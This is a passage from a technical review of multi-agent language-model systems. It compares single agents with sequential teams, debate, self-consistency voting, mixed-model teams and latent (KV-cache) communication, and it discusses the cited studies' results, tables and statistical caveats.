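#### The 100-token exception

With 100 tokens, every team except the ensemble beat the single agent. Tran and Kiela give this result little weight because a model can't produce a useful chain of reasoning in so few tokens. The budgets also weren't equal in practice. Google's documentation describes Gemini's thinking budget as a guide rather than a hard limit. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% as a single agent, with 84 reported thinking tokens, and 65.4% in the sequential team, with 281. The sequential team beat the single agent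 by an average of 12.7 points with the two Gemini models, but by only 2.1 with the two open models, whose limit the researchers could enforce.

#### Counting Gemini's tokens

Gemini's token counts are also hard to interpret at larger budgets. On MuSiQue with a budget of 10,000 tokens, the reported count for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent averaged 1,687 thinking tokens, but the visible reasoning came to only about 359. The sequential team's reported count was almost the same as the single agent's, but its visible reasoning came to about 977 tokens. Tran and Kiela therefore compared systems by requested budget, the only quantity they could control.

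The researchers also tested a longer prompt that told the single agent to look for ambiguities and weigh different interpretations before answering. With the 10,000-token budget, this prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on MuSiQue from 33.8% to 36.9% but lowered Qwen's from 27.1% to 24.8%. Changing the prompt could therefore matter almost as much as dividing the work among several agents.

Removing the token limit nearly closed the gap between the single agent and the sequential team for four of the five Gemini versions tested on MuSiQue. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest, scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% in the sequential team. Tran and Kiela take these runs as evidence that the single agent consistently does at least as well, but the size of its lead varied. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lead fell from 5.3 points with a 10,000-token budget to 0.2 with no limit, mainly because the single agent's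 score dropped to 29.6%.

### What the sequential gap measures

Of the five designs, the sequential team comes closest to testing message passing directly, because it works through the question one step after another, as a single agent does, but passes written results between workers. Missing evidence can't explain why it scores lower than the single agent, since every worker has the original question and no system has any documents. At the larger budgets, a shortage of tokens can't explain it either. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the Qwen team used 1,811 thinking tokens, more than the single agent, and still scored four points lower.

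The cause must then lie in how the team works. The planner fixes the steps before any agent has found any facts. Each worker's prompt tells it to perform only its own step and to be succinct, and the aggregator's prompt forbids it to solve the question itself. If the first worker names the wrong film studio, no later agent has the job of going back to correct the mistake, whereas a single agent can abandon its plan halfway.

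Handoffs may also do harm, because the next worker can't see which other studios the previous one considered. That harm would come from the boundary between workers, whereas a designer could change the rigid plan and the restrictive prompts without removing any boundary. Tran and Kiela's experiment doesn't separate these two sources of harm. Separating them would require giving the single agent the same plan and instructions, or giving each worker the previous one's full reasoning.

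Their error analysis gives a rough idea of how often the team found the right answer and then dropped it. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with a budget of 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 and only the sequential team was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent made the same kind of mistake in 9 of the 72.

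Tran and Kiela also report how often the correct answer appeared in the reasoning when both systems were wrong. If each system had kept every correct answer that appeared in its reasoning, the single agent's lead would have shrunk from 52 questions to about 43 with Gemini and from 36 to about 18 with Qwen. Dropped answers therefore explain at most a sixth of the gap with Gemini and half with Qwen. Even these shares may be too high, since an answer can appear in the reasoning as one guess among many. The analysis doesn't show whether the team dropped these answers at a handoff or within one agent's work.

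More often, the team never reached the right answer. With Gemini, the team mentioned about twice as many people, places and other named things in its reasoning as the single agent did. Tran and Kiela think this breadth helped the team answer some questions on which the single agent had considered too few possibilities, but more often led it away from the question.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi doesn't classify the sequential design as multi-agent. The design's calls form one chain, and each call reads only the question and earlier outputs from that chain, so he counts it as one agent thinking for longer. But the chain still has boundaries, because each worker's thinking isn't passed to the next. Without the sequential team, Tran and Kiela's study gives less support to the single agent. Debate beats the single agent by 0.2 points on average over all six budgets, though only because of the runs with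 100 tokens.

#### When a handoff helps

In Tran and Kiela's corruption test, the sequential team overtook the single agent because the team's score hardly changed. When random tokens replaced 70% of Qwen's thinking, the team lost 0.4 points and the single agent lost 6.0. A plausible reason is that each new worker starts with a clean copy of the question and the plan, and receives only a short written answer from the previous agent. Discarding the rest of that agent's state would then help the team by limiting how much damage is passed on.

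That loss left the single agent at 20.0%, the same score it got with a budget of only 100 thinking tokens. Thinking raises this model's score on these questions by about seven points at most, which limits how much a team could gain or lose by organising that thinking differently.

### One model in every role

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* comes closer to isolating the effect of the boundaries between agents. It first runs a workflow with separate agents, then has one model play every role in a single conversation, which keeps the roles and instructions the same but merges the agents' contexts.

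The workflows came from two programs that search automatically for good designs. AFlow already existed, and the paper introduces OneFlow, which favours fewer agents with longer prompts. GPT-4o mini ran all the workflows. The table gives scores in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one conversation |
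|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

Merging the contexts changed average scores little, raising OneFlow's by 0.4 points and lowering AFlow's by 1.2. These averages support the paper's conclusion that one agent can match the team, but AFlow's workflows lost 3.7 points on HotpotQA. AFlow had designed them for separate agents, and the longer shared history may have distracted the model.

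If boundaries between agents hurt performance much in these workflows, removing them should have clearly raised the scores. The contrast with Tran and Kiela's sequential team may come from what the agents pass on. GPT-4o mini has no separate thinking phase, so any reasoning it does is in its output, where the next agent can read it. The models in Tran and Kiela's study reason in a separate block of text that doesn't go to the next agent. The two studies also used different tasks and workflows, so this explanation is a guess.

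#### The savings depend on the measure

One conversation looks much cheaper than separate agents when the cost estimate accounts for cache reuse. For AFlow's workflows on HotpotQA, the estimated cost fell from $1.44 to $0.53. The researchers simulated an ideal cache, in which the model processes each piece of text only once, because they couldn't control the one behind GPT-4o mini. The saving would be smaller with a provider that charges for cached text.

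They also measured real runs with Qwen-3 8B on HumanEval:

| System | Problems solved | Tokens read | Tokens written | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow, separate agents | 86.8% | 2,302 | 1,753 | 55.0 |
| AFlow, one conversation | 90.5% | 3,269 | 1,739 | 53.5 |
| OneFlow, separate agents | 87.0% | 920 | 148 | 4.3 |
| OneFlow, one conversation | 87.4% | 1,288 | 159 | 4.8 |

The single conversation required about 40% more reading because each role saw the whole history. Reusing the cache avoided most of the computation for that reading but did not make the system noticeably faster. The separate agents used fewer total tokens, but the two arrangements took nearly the same time. The 3.7-point gain with AFlow's workflow is only about six of HumanEval's 164 problems.

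### Teams of different models

The same paper reports a small pilot with a team of different models, which no single model can simulate. AFlow could assign each role to GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku. The mixed workflow beat the best single-model workflow by 0.4 points on HotpotQA and 0.1 on MATH, tied on GSM8K, and scored 2.0 to 5.1 points lower on the other three benchmarks. The researchers caution that an automatic search may not have found the best way to combine the models.

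Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report larger gains in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They ran teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, using Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They counted compute as equal when the number of agent calls was equal. The agents could differ in model, persona (a prompt such as "You are a careful logician"), both or neither. They voted in one version and debated for four rounds in the other.

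| Team | Best average with voting | Best average with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no personas | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Different models, no personas | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Two agents that differed in both model and persona scored 67.7% with voting, compared with 65.3% for 16 identical agents. On ARC, a set of science questions, different personas alone made the agents' texts more varied than different models did. But with voting, they raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for different models, so agents that word their reasoning differently may still make the same mistakes.

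The same-model scores in this study are averages over three teams, one for each model. A mixed team can beat that average just because it includes the strongest model, so it is fairer to compare it with a team made up only of that model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes this comparison for four multi-agent frameworks that researchers had run with GPT, with Llama and with a mixture of the two. The mixed team beat the average of the two single-model teams by 2.0 to 5.8 points. It beat the better single-model team by 2.4, 2.3 and 0.3 points in three of the frameworks and scored 1.7 points lower in the fourth.

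The usual explanation for such gains is that different models make different mistakes, so that a vote can correct more of them. In the formula that Nguyen and colleagues use, n agents whose answers have a correlation of ρ are worth as many independent agents as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares teams whose agents all use the same model with teams that mix Qwen, Llama and Ministral. On hard arithmetic problems, the correlation between agents was about 0.54 in the same-model teams and 0.43 in the mixed ones. At those correlations, 30 agents are equivalent to about 1.8 independent agents when they share a model, and still only about 2.2 when the models are mixed.

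A lower correlation doesn't guarantee better answers either, because a weaker model can make different mistakes but also more of them. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined a small Llama model with a small Qwen model, the correlation fell by 0.175 but voting improved by only 0.3 points.

The way a team combines its answers matters too. An earlier study of Mixture-of-Agents, a design in which one model blends the answers of several others into one, found that a mixture of different models did better than any single model. But another earlier study found that copies of one model did better than a mixture. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, suggest that blending loses the best answer in a varied set and that a judge should pick one answer instead.

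They describe a judge by its quality s, which is 0 if it picks at random and 1 if it always picks the best answer. Let M be the average quality of the mixed team's answers, O the average quality of its best answer to each task, and μ the average quality of the best single model. In their model, mixing pays when s is greater than

s* = (μ − M) / (O − M)

Suppose the best model averages 80 points, the mixed team's answers average 70, and the team's best answer to each question averages 90. The threshold is then 0.5, so to match the best model, the judge has to recover at least half of the difference between a random choice and a perfect one.

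Maryanskyy and colleagues tested this on 42 tasks, with a single answer from Claude Opus as the baseline. A mixed team whose judge picked one answer had a win rate of 81.0% against the baseline. The mixed team's win rate was 49.6% with a majority vote and 17.9% when its answers were blended. A team of Opus copies with a judge reached 51.2%. When judges not involved in picking the answers repeated the evaluation, the effects shrank by 53% to 67% but kept the same direction.

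The team of Opus copies is a fairer comparison for the mixed team than the baseline, which made only one call. But the copies' answers were so alike that the independent judges scored all 756 comparisons involving that team as ties, and the team's own judge had nothing to choose between. More varied attempts by Opus might have narrowed the mixed team's lead.

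## Debate between models compared with independent sampling

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and arguments, and then answer again. Debate came close to the single agent at the larger budgets in Tran and Kiela's study, but both the multiple attempts at the question and the exchange of arguments might help. Independent sampling provides the attempts without the exchange, so comparing it with debate shows what the exchange adds.

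### The procedure and its control

The usual procedure comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. With three agents and three rounds, it works like this:

1. Each agent answers the question alone. The agents are normally copies of one model with the same prompt, so their answers differ only because the software picks tokens at random.
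2. Each agent receives the full responses that the other two have just written, along with a request to use them as additional information and answer again. It can keep its answer or change it.
3. The agents repeat this with the second-round responses.
4. The most common final answer becomes the team's answer.

Du, Li and colleagues reported that debate beat a single agent on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. But three agents debating for three rounds produce nine responses, while the single agent produces one. A fairer control is self-consistency, in which one model answers the question nine times independently and the most common answer is chosen.

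Huang, Chen and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). According to Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), the debates used three agents and two rounds on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Debate did no better than self-consistency with the same number of responses. This comparison covered only one debate setting and one fairly easy test, and several studies from 2026 are much more extensive.

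### Nine samples against three debaters

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared three-agent, three-round debates with nine independent samples for 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Each task had 100 problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine samples and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
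| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense (CSQA) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate and sampling both clearly beat a single answer on the last three tasks. The only significant difference between debate and sampling was on the commonsense questions, where sampling led by 2.3 points. The two methods produced about the same amount of text, but the debating models also had to read each other's responses. Debate therefore processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

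Most of the benefit of debating came from the first exchange. In a separate test with ten teams of three different models, average accuracy was 84.6% when the agents voted without discussion, 87.2% after one exchange, and between 87.0% and 87.5% after two, three or four. Some of the 2.6-point gain may come from extra computation, because the first exchange also raised the number of responses from three to six. The test did not include a vote over six independent answers for comparison.

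Ferreira and colleagues also found two errors in their set-up, each of which had looked like a finding about debate. At first, debate trailed sampling by 1.8 points. Five of the models write very long reasoning, and the growing transcript had filled their context windows and left no room for an answer. The scoring program counted the blank responses as wrong. When the researchers reran those debates with a window of 131,000 tokens, the deficit shrank to 0.06 points.

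The other error favoured debate, which led by 3.2 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. A limit of 4,096 thinking tokens had cut off the reasoning of eight models. This hurt the independent samples more, because debaters could start from each other's answers and finish sooner. With a limit of about 41,000 tokens, debate scored 54.3% and sampling 54.9%. In these corrected runs, debate typically generated about 60% as many tokens as sampling, so reading other agents' answers saved some reasoning on hard questions.

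Mixing models didn't give debate an advantage either. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate averaged 88.4%, while a vote over nine samples from the same three models averaged 89.4%. However, teams of only strong models did 0.4 points better when they debated, and one type of four-model team did 2.8 points better on MMLU. With this many comparisons, a few would favour debate by chance.

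### Revising with and without other agents' arguments

Self-consistency differs from debate in two ways, because it removes the chance to revise an answer as well as the other agents' arguments. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, kept the revisions and changed only what the agents read. They ran teams of ten copies of a model for three rounds, followed by a vote, in three versions:

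- **Debate:** each agent sees the other nine agents' answers, how confident they said they were, and a shortened version of their reasoning.
- **Self-correction:** each agent sees only its own previous answer.
- **Unrelated text:** each agent sees other agents' reasoning about different problems.

The tests were GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school mathematics problems with large and unusual ones, and a selection of difficult MMLU subjects. The table gives accuracy in percent after the third round.

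| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

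Self-correction beat debate in every row, though Llama's differences were small enough to be due to chance. In the third round, debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. On GSM-Hard, Qwen did better after reading solutions to unrelated problems than after reading solutions to the problem it was working on. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated solutions may have contained useful examples of arithmetic, but relevant arguments should have been even more useful.

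They blame conformity for much of debate's poor performance. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of Qwen's agents agreed on the leading answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction, yet the debating teams were right less often. At least one of the ten agents had the correct answer on 74.3% of questions after debate and on 87.7% after self-correction. Reading other agents' arguments evidently narrowed the range of answers and eliminated some correct ones.

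Another of their measures is less convincing. They subtract a team's accuracy from the share of questions on which at least one agent was right, and treat the difference as correct knowledge that the team discarded because of conformity. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, this difference was 13.7 points after debate but 21.0 after self-correction, where the agents couldn't conform to anyone. The measure also counts lucky guesses as knowledge, and with ten agents and four options, one agent will often be right by luck.

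The debates also kept arguments short. The prompts asked for no more than four lines of reasoning, and the software cut what other agents saw to about 140 tokens. When Ministral could write only 350 tokens per response on MMLU-Hard, 82% of its final debate responses ended before they reached an answer, and debate trailed self-correction by 26.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it trailed by 3.3 points. Length doesn't explain Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard, where nearly all responses were complete.

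### The cost of reading other agents' messages

Nguyen and colleagues, whose budget makes reading and thinking share one window of tokens, also measured how accuracy depends on the room left for reasoning, g:

accuracy = p_max · g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ)

Here p_max is the accuracy the model reaches with no token limit, g₀ is the token limit at which it reaches half that accuracy, and κ sets how sharply accuracy rises around g₀. The estimates for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K are p_max = 87.4%, g₀ = 256 and κ = 6.9. The value of g₀ is close to the median length of the model's solutions, 264 tokens. The model usually fails when the limit is much lower than this, and gains little when it is much higher.

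Suppose the window is 1,600 tokens. A GSM8K question takes up about 128 tokens, the overhead is 64, and Nguyen and colleagues allow 320 for each message from another agent. The formula then gives:

| Agents in the debate | Tokens left for reasoning | Predicted accuracy of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,408 | 87.4% |
| 3 | 768 | 87.4% |
| 4 | 448 | 85.6% |
| 5 | 128 | 0.7% |

Adding a fourth agent to a debate has little effect on the others, but adding a fifth leaves every agent with too few tokens to finish a solution. In self-consistency, agents don't read each other's messages, so each keeps 1,408 tokens regardless of the number of agents.

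To find the best size for a debate, Nguyen and colleagues weigh this loss against the benefit of more votes. They choose the number of agents n that maximises

S(n) = δ(n) · √n_eff(n)

where δ is the probability that an agent gives the right answer minus the probability that it gives the most common wrong one, and n_eff is the equivalent number of independent agents. As n grows, n_eff rises more and more slowly while δ falls. If δ is negative, extra votes only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

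The theory implies that the first vote in a debate can't be more accurate than self-consistency with the same window and number of agents. It somewhat underestimates debate, because it assumes agents have the smaller allowance even for their first answers, when they have no messages to read. Debate can make up the difference only if reading other agents' arguments raises p_max enough, which would be about 1.8 points in the example with four agents.

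Nguyen and colleagues tested how reading another agent's answer affects accuracy, giving agents 2,048 tokens for reasoning whether or not they read one. Reading one other agent's answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 2.0 points on GSM8K and 3.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. It raised Falcon3-7B's accuracy on the same benchmarks by 2.3 and 4.1 points, respectively.

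The main experiment covered five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, four sets of questions, seven windows from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, and groups of two to eight agents. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 915 of the 980 combinations (93%), even though the debaters had a round of revision. Self-consistency was better by a statistically significant margin in 57% of the combinations, and debate was in 0.5%.

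The 93% figure depends heavily on the choice of windows. With a 1,200-token window, self-consistency led by an average of 42 points, largely because many debaters had almost no room to reason. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen between 6,000 and 32,000 tokens on GSM8K and used the best group size for each method, debate and self-consistency were never more than 0.7 points apart, which is within chance. Many current models have much larger windows than these, so the result matters mostly for systems that deliberately limit them. When the window is large enough, reading other agents' messages doesn't reduce accuracy by crowding out reasoning, but it still uses compute.

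Debate did better when compared with a single agent that could reason for longer. Nguyen and colleagues gave a single agent up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning, and debates by Qwen and Falcon beat it by 0.2 to 9.9 points. The single agent typically stopped after about 275 tokens on GSM8K and 535 on MMLU-Pro, leaving most of its allowance unused. Self-consistency had the same advantage over the single agent as debate did, which suggests that the gain came from making several attempts. Tran and Kiela, in contrast, found that a single agent usually did at least as well as debate.

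### Evidence for debate and mixture-of-agents

Wunderlich and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, and varied the number of samples, agents and rounds. They also tested mixture-of-agents, which arranges agents in layers:

1. In the first layer, several agents called proposers answer independently.
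2. In each middle layer, every proposer reads all the answers from the layer before and combines them into a new answer.
3. In the last layer, one aggregator reads the latest answers and writes the final one.

Debaters can keep earlier exchanges in their contexts, whereas agents in this design receive only the previous layer's answers. The agents can be different models, but in this comparison they were all copies of Llama. The table shows the best result for each method using up to about 20 times the compute needed for a single answer.

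| Method | Best setting | Responses written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | | 1 | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 10 | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 8 | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4% |

Self-consistency scored 1.3 points lower than debate and 2.7 points lower than mixture-of-agents. The choice of questions doesn't explain why debate did better in this study, since Ferreira and colleagues also used MMLU-Pro and found that sampling beat debate by an average of 2.0 points. Llama wasn't unusually capable either, as several of their models scored well above 64.3% on their sample of the test.

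The studies measure compute differently. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate running time from the number of operations and the time the hardware takes to load the model's weights. Under their assumptions, reading a token takes about a twelfth as long as writing one, so reading other agents' messages adds little time. Counting total tokens would make debate appear to use much more compute. But self-consistency did no better with 20 samples than with 10, so giving it more compute wouldn't have closed the gap.

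Chance is a more likely explanation for debate's lead. A difference of 1.3 points is 13 questions out of 1,000, and each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. Every method answered the same questions, which should make the differences more reliable than the separate scores, but the researchers didn't test them for significance. They also tried about a dozen settings for debate and only a few for self-consistency, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. These problems also affect the result for mixture-of-agents, but its lead is twice as large and its accuracy rose fairly steadily as the system grew.

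Mixture-of-agents could plausibly have an advantage because an aggregator can adopt a well-argued minority answer that a vote would reject, but poor proposals can also mislead it. When Wunderlich and colleagues replaced the proposers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the system scored 52.9%, although the larger model that wrote the final answer scored 64.3% on its own. With large proposers and a small aggregator, the system scored 69.6%, so the quality of the proposals mattered much more than the quality of the aggregator.

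### What a tie with voting means

A tie between debate and self-consistency shows that exchanging arguments added little to what a vote provides. It doesn't show whether one continuous context would have done better, because self-consistency also divides the work among separate runs, whose answers are combined only in the vote.

A tie between debate and independent sampling is also weak evidence that information was lost in the text. The debaters in these studies are mostly copies of one model with the same question and no private documents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's result implies that their messages can't contain evidence about the answer that the group didn't already share. An argument could reach another agent intact and still add nothing, because that agent could have produced it too.

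The arguments did influence the agents that read them. Ferreira and colleagues found that debaters changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. The corrections may not improve the team's result, however. If three agents answer 12, 12 and 15, and the right answer is 12, the third agent may correct its mistake after reading the others' arguments, but a majority vote on the original answers would have chosen 12 anyway.

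Ferreira and colleagues note that debate's clearest successes in earlier research came from settings where debaters had information the judge lacked. To test whether text limits a debate, researchers would need to keep the agents and procedure the same and change only the medium, for example by having the agents exchange embeddings instead of words.

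## Passing internal states between models instead of text

Latent communication means passing internal states between models instead of text. It is the most direct test of whether communicating through text makes divided systems worse. If converting states to text substantially hurts performance, a team of agents should do clearly better when they exchange vectors instead and nothing else changes.

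Few experiments change only the channel. Some also change how the sender reasons, and others add a trained component that can improve the receiver's answers whatever the message contains.

### What the agents send

CIPHER, which Pham and colleagues introduced in 2023 for debates between models, stays closest to ordinary text. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, describe its messages as averages over the vocabulary:

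1. The sender computes a probability for every token, as it does when writing text.
2. It multiplies each token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up when it reads that token, by the token's probability.
3. It adds up the results and sends the sum in place of a token.
4. The receiver takes in the sum where it would normally take in an embedding.

After "so long and thanks for", the sum would be 0.44 times the embedding of "all", plus 0.33 times that of "the", plus 0.15 times that of "your", and so on. The receiver gets information about every likely word, not just the one the software happened to pick. The receiver can't recover the exact probabilities, though. In Qwen3-4B, an embedding has 2,560 numbers and the vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so many different sets of probabilities produce the same sum.

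Hidden states from later layers reflect more of the sender's processing than embeddings do. Ramesh and Li (2025) combine the hidden states of two agents at an intermediate layer. Du, Wang and colleagues propose Interlat, a method for passing hidden states from a reasoning agent to an actor. It compresses the reasoning agent's last-layer hidden states and trains an adapter, a small added network, so that the actor can use them.

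Other methods send the KV cache. LatentMAS, from Zou and colleagues, needs no training and works like this:

1. The first agent processes the question and its instructions, which fills its cache.
2. It takes a fixed number of latent steps. Before each hidden state goes back in, a fixed matrix, computed once from the model's own embeddings, makes it resemble an ordinary input. Adding this matrix raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points on three tests.
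3. The software copies the keys and values from every layer, for the prompt as well as the latent steps, and places them in front of the second agent's own cache.
4. The second agent attends to both caches, takes its own latent steps and passes on the result.
5. Only the last agent writes text.

The agents must have layers of the same shape, and in the experiments they were copies of one model. Cache-to-Cache, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2025, connects different models through a trained network called a fuser. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, explain how it works:

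1. Both models process the same prompt, and the method pairs up their layers and tokens.
2. For each pair, the fuser joins the sender's key to the receiver's key, converts the result to the receiver's size and mixes the two in a small network.
3. From this mixture it computes an update Δ and a set of weights α, one for each part of the key.
4. A gate g, which training pushes towards 0 or 1, turns the update off or on for the whole layer.
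5. The fuser adds the update to the receiver's key R, giving R′ = R + g · α · Δ. A second copy of the network does the same for the values.

The receiver then answers from the altered cache. Training changes only the fuser, but the fuser has 478 million parameters for two models that total 1.1 billion. Rossi and colleagues built a version with 19.4 million parameters that processes keys and values together and compresses them. It scored higher than the original on all four tests they used.

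### LatentMAS against text teams and single models

Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with teams that had the same roles but communicated in text, and with one model answering alone. Their sequential team has a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. In their hierarchical team, specialists in mathematics, science and code work independently, and a summariser combines their results. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B.

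| Test | Single | Sequential, text | Sequential, latent | Hierarchical, text | Hierarchical, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 95.6 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 91.0 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 93.3 | 93.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 81.1 | 92.3 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 53.0 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 64.8 | 69.5 | 74.6 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
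| HumanEval+ (code) | 74.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 76.8 | 78.0 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 39.9 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 43.0 | 46.9 |

Most of the gain over a single model comes from having a team at all. The sequential text team beat the single model by an average of 7.2 points, and switching from text to caches added another 1.3. In the hierarchical team, the switch added 0.7 points.

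Zou and colleagues made 60 such comparisons between text and latent teams, using three Qwen3 models and two Llama models. The latent team scored higher in 45, the text team in 9, and they tied in 6. The text team's largest lead was 1.6 points, on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, and the latent team's largest was 5.4, on HumanEval+ with Qwen3-14B. On average, the latent team led by 1.2 points. Zou and colleagues report average gains of 2.8% for sequential teams and 4.6% for hierarchical ones, but the gains in their tables average only 1.4 and 0.9 points. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so a lead of 3.3 points there means one more problem solved.

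The gains in speed are much larger. LatentMAS was about four times as fast as the text teams and wrote 71% to 84% fewer tokens, because only the last agent writes anything. It usually wrote fewer tokens than the single model but took longer. The single model gave only one response, with the same length limit as each agent in a text team, and Zou and colleagues didn't test taking a vote over several of its responses. Their results therefore don't show that a latent team would beat a single model with equal compute.

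#### Changing only the channel

LatentMAS changes both how agents reason and how they communicate. Zou and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to test the two changes separately. The middle rows of the table below come from that experiment, and the outer rows repeat the sequential team's results.

| Reasoning | Message | GSM8K | MBPP+ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 92.3 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Text | Cache | 90.1 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
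| Latent | Text | 85.5 | 66.4 | 65.9 |
| Latent | Cache | 93.8 | 74.6 | 75.3 |

Zou and colleagues compare the middle rows with the last one and conclude that latent reasoning and latent messages both contribute to the gain. Comparing the first two rows is a better test of text as a channel, because the agents reason in text in both. Replacing the text messages with caches lowered accuracy by 2.2, 1.5 and 3.8 points.

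Their theorem predicts no large gain here, since a copy of the same model can rebuild the sender's state from a full transcript. The theorem doesn't explain the drop, which may come from the earlier agent's instructions remaining in the cache, or from chance.

Passing the cache works much better than passing text when the sender has reasoned in latent steps, because the sender has no transcript to pass on and has to describe its state in words. But that comparison exaggerates the difference, because the text message could contain only the last 128 tokens the sender wrote. Latent messages may therefore be useful mainly because they let models in a team reason in latent steps.

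### Messages between different models

A receiver with different weights can't rebuild the sender's state from a transcript, so latent communication can add more when the models differ. Results for Cache-to-Cache support this at a small scale. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, it scored 54.0% on ARC-Challenge, against 49.5% with text messages and 39.9% for the receiver alone. It also beat text by 1.5 points on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU academic test, and by 6.8 points on OpenBookQA, a science question set. Rossi and colleagues took the text scores from the original Cache-to-Cache paper and didn't rerun those tests.

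*See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models and a pair from different families. Its adapter removes the sender's position information from the keys, converts the keys and values with a separate small network for each part of the cache, and adds the receiver's position information. The adapter is trained first to reproduce the cache the receiver would have computed from the same text, and then to help the receiver write correct solutions. The sender processes the question but writes nothing. The table shows accuracy in percent when the receiver, Qwen3-4B, is also given the question.

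| Message to Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Redux | MedQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 44.2 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 88.0 |
| Text from Qwen3-8B | 89.4 | 63.2 | 91.0 | 79.4 | 66.5 | 87.0 |
| Cache from Qwen3-8B | 91.8 | 83.4 | 93.0 | 77.9 | 66.3 | 89.6 |
| Text from Qwen3-14B | 90.6 | 60.2 | 89.8 | 80.6 | 69.9 | 85.0 |
| Cache from Qwen3-14B | 91.1 | 82.6 | 91.9 | 77.7 | 63.0 | 88.8 |
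| Text from Mistral-7B | 72.3 | 46.2 | 78.3 | 66.0 | 54.2 | 75.2 |
| Cache from Mistral-7B | 90.4 | 79.6 | 91.3 | 74.5 | 62.0 | 83.8 |

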